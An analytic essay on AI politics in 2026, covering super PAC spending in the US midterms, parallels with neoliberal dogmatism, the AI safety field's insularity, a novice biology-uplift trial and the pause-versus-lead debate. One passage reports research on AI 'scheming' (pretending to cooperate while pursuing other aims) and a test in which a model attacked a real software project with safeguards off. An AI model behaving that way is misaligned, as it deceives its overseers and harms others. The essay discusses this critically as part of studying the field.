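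Public First, which started a few months later, wants binding rules for the most advanced systems. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given $40 million in total to an associated charity, on condition that none of it pays for election campaigns. That condition keeps Anthropic's money out of advertisements, though it may free other donors' money to pay for them. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they linked to the AI industry. Their backers include AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

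The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

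Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. By Gage's count, it backed candidates in three competitive races, for the Senate in South Carolina and for the House in Montana and North Carolina, and all three lost. In Florida, the Democrat it backed beat a Republican backed by the other network, Public First.

Public First backed candidates of both parties. Gage names nine of them. All four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and ran in San Francisco, and four of the five Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together advertised that all 11 of their targets were defeated. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so they had ten targets. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

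Win rates are not very informative unless they separate safe seats from close ones. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) breaks down the advertised success rate of the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which was about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from about $50 million to $250 million because they measure different things. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts what AI companies and investors paid into political action committees, whether or not the committees had spent it.

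| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |
| $185 million | Money paid into AI committees | *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates in official filings up to 6 November | Gage |
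| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries only | Sledge |

Of Gage's $72.3 million, $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the groups that favour regulation. On that measure the groups that favour regulation spent more, despite their reputation for being outspent. But the filings probably leave out a good deal of spending. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, so it used far more than the $27.9 million that the whole industry side reported. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, says the network sent more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks the disclosure rules. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that some money also went to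 state elections, which totals for House and Senate seats leave out.

The figures differ even for single races. Federal filings show $3.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina, while press reports put the amount at $4.8 million.

### How much was due to data centres?

Voters dislike data centres. They sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, the exception being Harwood, North Dakota. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win Congress. Graham's opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won a Senate seat in a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998.

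None of this measures how many votes changed because of data centres. Local measures reach the ballot where residents already object, so the 40 out of 41 result is weak evidence about the rest of the country. Exit poll respondents can name several major factors, and this question combined data centres with AI in general. Most of the advertising that AI groups paid for was about health care, the cost of living and corruption, and did not mention AI, so voters who saw it could hardly have been choosing between the two networks' policies.

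The best available comparison is between Republicans on different sides of the AI dispute. In close races, those whom Public First backed for favouring regulation mostly lost, and so did those whom Leading the Future backed for opposing it. Their party seems to have mattered more than their position on AI. Data centres may still have hurt Republicans as a group, if voters blamed the party in the White House for them. Researchers could check this by comparing the swing to the Democrats in counties where a data centre had been proposed with the swing in similar counties where none had.

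## What did ideological rigidity cost, and is AI safety exposed to the same cost?

Donors can distort a movement's ideas, but a movement can also fail because its members hold on to ideas that events have made outdated. Critics of the neoliberals usually call this dogmatism, but they use the word for three attitudes that have different consequences.

| Attitude | What stays fixed | Free-market example | AI safety example |
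|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast principle | A value | People should be free to trade without asking officials | Nobody should gamble with everyone's survival |
| Refusal to compromise | A demand | An IEA author recommends a measure that no government will adopt | A campaigner accepts nothing less than a halt |
| Refusal to update | A claim about the world | A money-supply figure still predicts inflation, even after it has stopped doing so | Chatbots let novices make viruses, whatever the trials find |

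People can hold one of these attitudes without the others. An IEA author could follow Seldon's rule, recommend something politically hopeless, and still withdraw it if new figures undermined the case, while a minister could compromise routinely without ever reconsidering a belief. Blundell's remark that he would favour freedom even if socialism brought prosperity expresses a value, which statistics can't refute. But people who feel sure of that value may stop checking the factual claims that go with it, such as the claim that free markets make countries rich. Geoffrey Howe, Thatcher's first chancellor, conceded something like this in a 2007 interview that Vaughan quotes, saying that anyone might miss the consequences of pushing an ideological case too far.

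### When money stopped predicting prices

Howe's four-year plan set falling targets for money growth. In the first year, sterling M3, a measure of cash and sterling bank deposits, was meant to grow by 7 to 11 per cent but grew by about 18 per cent.

The government's own free-market reforms caused part of the overshoot. In 1979 it abolished controls on moving money abroad, and in June 1980 it ended a scheme, nicknamed the corset, that penalised banks for taking in too many deposits. Banks had been arranging loans off their books to avoid the penalty, and they now moved that lending back onto them. M3 jumped, although people did not necessarily have more to spend. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had pointed out in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials try to use it for control.

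Most other signs suggested that policy was too tight. Interest rates had reached 17 per cent, the strong pound was hurting exporters, and unemployment was rising towards three million. Meeting the M3 money supply target would have required raising interest rates again, but in March 1981 ministers cut them by two points, partly on the advice of Alan Walters, Thatcher's monetarist adviser. A year later they raised the target range and began to watch several measures of money. Nigel Lawson, who had shaped the plan as a junior minister, suspended the M3 target as chancellor in October 1985.

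In the United States the weak point was velocity, the pace at which money changes hands, which monetarists had expected to be predictable. In growth rates, their identity is roughly:

inflation = growth of money + growth of velocity − growth of output

The velocity of M1, which counts cash and current accounts, had risen by about 3 per cent a year for three decades. If M1 grows by 10 per cent and output by 4 per cent, that trend implies inflation of 9 per cent, but a 3 per cent fall in velocity implies inflation of only 3 per cent. Velocity fell from 1982 because interest rates were dropping and Congress had allowed current accounts to pay interest, so people left more money in them. The Federal Reserve set its M1 target aside in October 1982, when unemployment was above 10 per cent, and stopped announcing one in 1987. Inflation, which Vaughan puts at 14.8 per cent in March 1980, was below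 3 per cent when Volcker was reappointed in 1983.

Friedman adjusted more slowly than the officials. He warned in 1983 that rapid money growth would bring back high inflation, but it did not return. Twenty years later he told the *Financial Times* that using the quantity of money as a target "has not been a success" and that he was no longer sure he would push it as hard as he once had.

Monetary targets did limited harm because the people in charge broke their own rule. Even so, ministers who trusted M3 in 1980 believed that policy was looser than it was while factories were closing. The government may also have been wrong to drop the targets. The British monetarist Tim Congdon blames the boom of the late 1980s on neglect of the money supply, and inflation was back above 10 per cent in 1990. If he is right, the government gave up too much of the theory along with the faulty measure.

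### Deregulation and the crash of 2008

In passages of *Masters of the Universe* that Vaughan quotes, Stedman Jones makes a more serious charge about finance. He calls the crisis of 2007–8 the direct result of a culture that gave the free market a "divine status", and says governments rarely tested their commitment to markets against evidence. He names four measures, some much more strongly linked to the crash than others.

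| Measure | What changed | Link to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Garn–St Germain Act, 1982 | American savings banks could make riskier loans | Distant; it contributed to the savings banks' own collapse in the 1980s |
| "Big Bang", 1986 | London's stock exchange opened to outside firms and price competition | Indirect; the first losses came from American mortgages |
| Repeal of the Glass–Steagall rules, 1999 | Ordinary banks and investment banks could belong to one company | Weak; Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were separate investment banks |
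| No federal regulation of most privately traded derivatives, 1998–2000 | Firms could sell contracts insuring mortgage securities without setting aside enough to pay | Strong; the insurer AIG did this and needed a government rescue |

The decision to leave most derivatives unregulated is the best evidence that policymakers refused to update their views. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed asking whether these contracts needed more regulation. Alan Greenspan, the head of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Rubin, the Treasury Secretary, opposed even asking. A few months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivative positions, almost failed. Congress still passed a law in 2000 that kept regulators away from most of the market. In October 2008 Greenspan told a congressional committee that he had been wrong to presume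 that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their own shareholders.

One could object that no single doctrine caused the 2008 financial crisis. German banks owned by regional governments lost heavily on American mortgage securities, and Spain and Ireland had property crashes. The official American inquiry split along party lines in 2011. Its six Democratic appointees mainly blamed failures of regulation. Three of the four Republicans listed ten causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth, Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, blamed government housing policy. Evidently, people on both sides refused to update their views. Still, regulation probably made a difference, since Canada supervised its banks more strictly and had no bank failures.

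Not all free-market economists shared the faith. Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago warned central bankers in August 2005 that bankers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks, and the economist Lawrence Summers dismissed his premise as slightly Luddite. Chicago school economists could produce the right warning, but the officials who had absorbed the simple version of the doctrine largely dismissed it.

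### The think tanks and the radical right

Free-market think tanks responded to the nationalist right with a different kind of rigidity. *Atlas asunder?* (Vucetic 2024) covers 146 documents that 52 think tanks in the Atlas Network published between 2017 and 2022. The think tanks held to their views on markets and globalisation and campaigned hard against left-wing parties, but mostly ignored the radical right. Vucetic's summary for general readers, *Neoliberal Thinkers in the Age of Trump* (CIPS), adds that this pattern held across regions and that only a few think tanks openly took authoritarian positions. Vucetic interprets the silence as accommodation and compares it to neoliberals' support for Pinochet.

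The silence is hard to interpret, because the 52 think tanks are about a tenth of the network and an institute that studies taxes may think nationalism is outside its subject. But the same institutes treated left-wing parties as part of their subject. Many radical-right parties want tariffs and weaker courts, which conflict directly with the network's stated aim of free markets under the rule of law, yet these think tanks kept the same opponent. Vaughan had listed having an enemy among the neoliberals' useful tactics, and this fixed focus was its drawback.

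The historian Quinn Slobodian goes further in *Hayek's Bastards* (2025), as David Runciman explains in the London Review of Books. Hayek believed that people had evolved an instinct for solidarity that pulled them towards socialism, so a market society would have to make concessions such as a minimal safety net. In the 1990s some members of the Mont Pelerin Society decided that socialism had survived in environmentalism, feminism and campaigns for racial justice. They reversed Hayek's argument, using claims about evolved differences between races and sexes to defend capitalism against these movements. Rothbard, whose research the Volker Fund had once paid for, ended up promoting David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan.

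Runciman objects that Slobodian traces who knew whom but does not show how the ideas reached the mainstream, or which of them mattered. Connections alone prove little about influence, whether the history is hostile, like Slobodian's, or flattering to the Mont Pelerin Society.

Many neoliberals also fought the nationalists. The Cato Institute in Washington opposed Trump's tariffs and his limits on immigration. Germany's Hayek Society split in 2015, when its chair, Karen Horn, resigned after warning of a drift to the right, and dozens of members left with her. Such disagreement was normal among people who had quarrelled for decades over gold and floating currencies, and CIPS concedes that the early members "disagreed a lot". The founders' promise not to create an orthodoxy kept debate open, but it also left members with no agreed way to decide when a colleague had abandoned the doctrine.

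### How closed is the AI safety field?

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how members of the field form and pass on beliefs through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that these practices sustain one "epistemic community", Haas's term for expert networks. In an interview with Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed described how funding spread the field's ideas. The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer scientists to take time off teaching, and they treated the money as an ordinary grant without asking what beliefs lay behind it. Ahmed also kept meeting people who said they did not agree with all of effective altruism but liked the community.

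Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same closeness from inside. Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of donors pays for the main training programmes, and researchers, grant-makers and company staff often live and socialise together in a few cities. Researchers need the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, an online venue for technical work, and working on the subject professionally is not enough. The Mont Pelerin Society also chose its own members, but unlike the Forum, it never had to judge experiments.

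That difference matters because experiments need outsiders to check them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and Navaie calculates that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even 28 per cent would be low for a field that warns of irreversible mistakes.

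Critics have already applied this worry to research on "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing other aims. In 2025, a group of researchers quoted by Transformer compared such work to 1970s studies in which scientists claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that a small group of overlapping authors who expect dangerous AI may read too much into odd behaviour. The July 2026 test at the AI Security Institute partly addresses this criticism, because the model attacked a real software project rather than a fictional character, but bad behaviour with the safeguards off does not prove a hidden aim.

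People in AI safety have answered the charge of insularity. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", so safety researchers had few other places to work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that the three months a conference takes to publish a paper are like three years elsewhere. That speed is a reason to publish early, but the work still needs outside checks afterwards.

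Members of the AI safety community also criticise it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in the field about the community's big mistakes, and their answers included being too insular, supporting the leading AI companies, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause. The last two answers suggest that the interviewees disagreed on some things.

The critics' methods were not very open either. The editors of the special issue that carried Ahmed's article told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed one another's papers because reviewers elsewhere had objected to work critical of the computing community.

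### Safety and ethics

Much of the criticism comes from AI ethics, a field that studies harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two complaints that keep AI ethics and AI safety apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Safety researchers say that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

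To measure the separation between safety and ethics researchers, Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Researchers' preference for their own camp was similar on both sides, at 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics.

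The headline number exaggerates the gap. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had published work with keywords from both fields. The study also stresses that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors account for 58 per cent of the shortest links between the camps. But a few well-connected people hold most research networks together, and the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random. The strongest evidence is of a real but moderate gap: only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five steps of co-authorship, against 21.5 per cent with random labels.

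Some ethics writers reject the safety field more fundamentally. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace it to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they connect to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their argument and objects that AI companies wrote their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that AI affects. An idea's origins do not show whether it is true. The objection about the lack of consultation is harder to dismiss, because California and New York have since written such frameworks into law.

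Others think the two fields already have more in common than their members admit. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that most dealt with ordinary engineering problems, such as systems that fail on noisy data. They warn that presenting safety as a matter of human extinction excludes researchers who work on it for other reasons and creates resistance among people who doubt the extinction argument. But their search terms included "robust", so many of the papers probably come from engineers with no connection to the field Ahmed described, and the review is weak evidence that this field is diverse.

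*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Both groups shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. It recommends that the two fields work on these problems together without pretending to agree on everything else. Legislators could use such an alliance now, since independent audits would serve both sides.

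### Who changed their minds?

The evidence on when advanced AI might arrive moved towards the AI safety field's view. For years most leading researchers thought machines with general abilities were too distant to worry about. Hinton had put them 30 to 50 years away or more. After seeing what systems like GPT-4 could do, he left Google in May 2023 and said he no longer believed that. Bengio changed his mind in the same months. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and did not change his. Universities followed more slowly. Naomi Saphra of Harvard told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, and applications to one large training programme grew about twentyfold in three years.

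These were mostly outsiders who came to accept what the field had long believed. A result that contradicts the field's beliefs is a better test of whether its members are rigid.

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that within two or three years AI could let many more people carry out large biological attacks. By early 2025 an OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. That summer *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. Researchers at the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks. Half could use the internet, and half could also use chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some with their biological safeguards removed. Each had to keep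 human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which are skills needed to build a dangerous one.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 5.2 per cent of the group with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group with only the internet, or about four people against five. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 narrower measures, although the trend was not statistically significant. The results do count against AI having had a large effect in mid-2025.

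Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the answers:

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
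| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, this time knowing the result. They estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, as 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. A small change is reasonable, because the estimate also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists. Respondents' answers beforehand also indicated that the median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without.

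A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The article warns against relying on the trial alone, because four new leading models came out during it and 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image to a chatbot, which suggests they had not learned to use the tools well.

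Anthropic did not relax its rules. In May 2025 it had introduced stricter protections because it could not rule out that a new model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) still treats the company's models as having reached the lower of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers types that already exist. Much stronger models have appeared since the trial, so this judgement may well be right. But no single trial can "rule out" a danger, which is the standard Anthropic uses. Anthropic could show that it is open to evidence by announcing which result would lead it to remove the protections, as the forecasters did for their estimates.

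Some in the field responded that novices were the wrong people to study, because AI will help trained biologists do harm before it helps novices. This is plausible, and nobody has yet run a comparable trial with experts. But before the novice trial's result, governments had heard much more about the risk from novices than about the risk from experts.

### Stop, or stay ahead?

The sharpest dispute within AI safety in late 2026 is over whether companies that fear advanced AI should be building it. Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI want governments to stop the development of more powerful systems. Anthropic's leaders and many researchers think somebody will build these systems anyway. They think careful developers should stay at the front, where they can study the most capable models, influence the rules and use their lead to slow down when it matters.

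Anthropic tested this argument in practice on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

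Both sides can cite this episode. A leading company slowed down voluntarily, which some campaigners had doubted any company would do. But its six-week slowdown gave everyone else only a few extra days.

The disagreement is about how much a lead helps safety. If a careful company is three months ahead, it can spend at most three months on safety before a rival reaches the same abilities. That helps only if the remaining safety problems take about that long to solve. Campaigners for a halt think they will take far longer than any realistic lead would allow. Their proposal needs the United States and China to agree, and it needs inspectors who can detect secret training. Neither country signed even the mild Paris Call in November. Companies that tried to stop together without a law would risk more antitrust suits.

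Campaigners who demand a halt refuse to compromise, but they can still update their views. Their demand has changed with the technology, and nobody now proposes going back to the level of GPT-4, where campaigners wanted to pause in 2023. The argument for staying ahead is more likely to become unfalsifiable. Transformer describes company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then say they must build quickly, before worse people do. That argument can justify continuing whether rivals are close, because the company must not slow down, or far behind, because it can carry on safely. The November delay is evidence that the argument can sometimes lead a company to do less. To make the claim testable, Anthropic would have to say in advance what would make it stop for longer.

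Public First's associated charity, which Anthropic helps to fund, campaigns for transparency and stronger oversight. It said in June that it had raised a total of $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). No organisation that wants a halt is known to have political money on that scale, so legislators are likely to hear the more moderate case more often.

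### The opposite danger

A movement can also adapt until its words mean very little. "Safety" already means different things to different officials. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) with California's SB 1047. The Blueprint treated a system as safe if independent audits had checked it and it did not discriminate. SB 1047 was concerned with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could pass either standard and fail the other. Biden's executive order used the word for a wide range of concerns, from civil rights to biological weapons.

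Wang sees an advantage in the vagueness of "safety", because groups that disagree can cooperate under a word that each understands in its own way. The vagueness also lets others adopt the word. Wang notes that limits on selling chips to China came to be treated as a safety measure, although worse relations between the United States and China might make a catastrophe more likely.

Philosophers have argued over whether the field should accept a wide definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the view that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and find that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. A wide definition would bring in the ethics researchers and engineers whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want to include. It would also let a company describe its spam filter as safety research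 while spending nothing on the dangers that SB 1047 addressed.

Friedman complained that Volcker's policy was monetarist only in rhetoric, while others complained that monetarists would not listen. AI safety could easily face both problems too. SB 53 lists the subjects a company's safety framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and outside assessment, but each company decides how strict its commitments are. A company can therefore comply with the law using a framework that would never stop a release.
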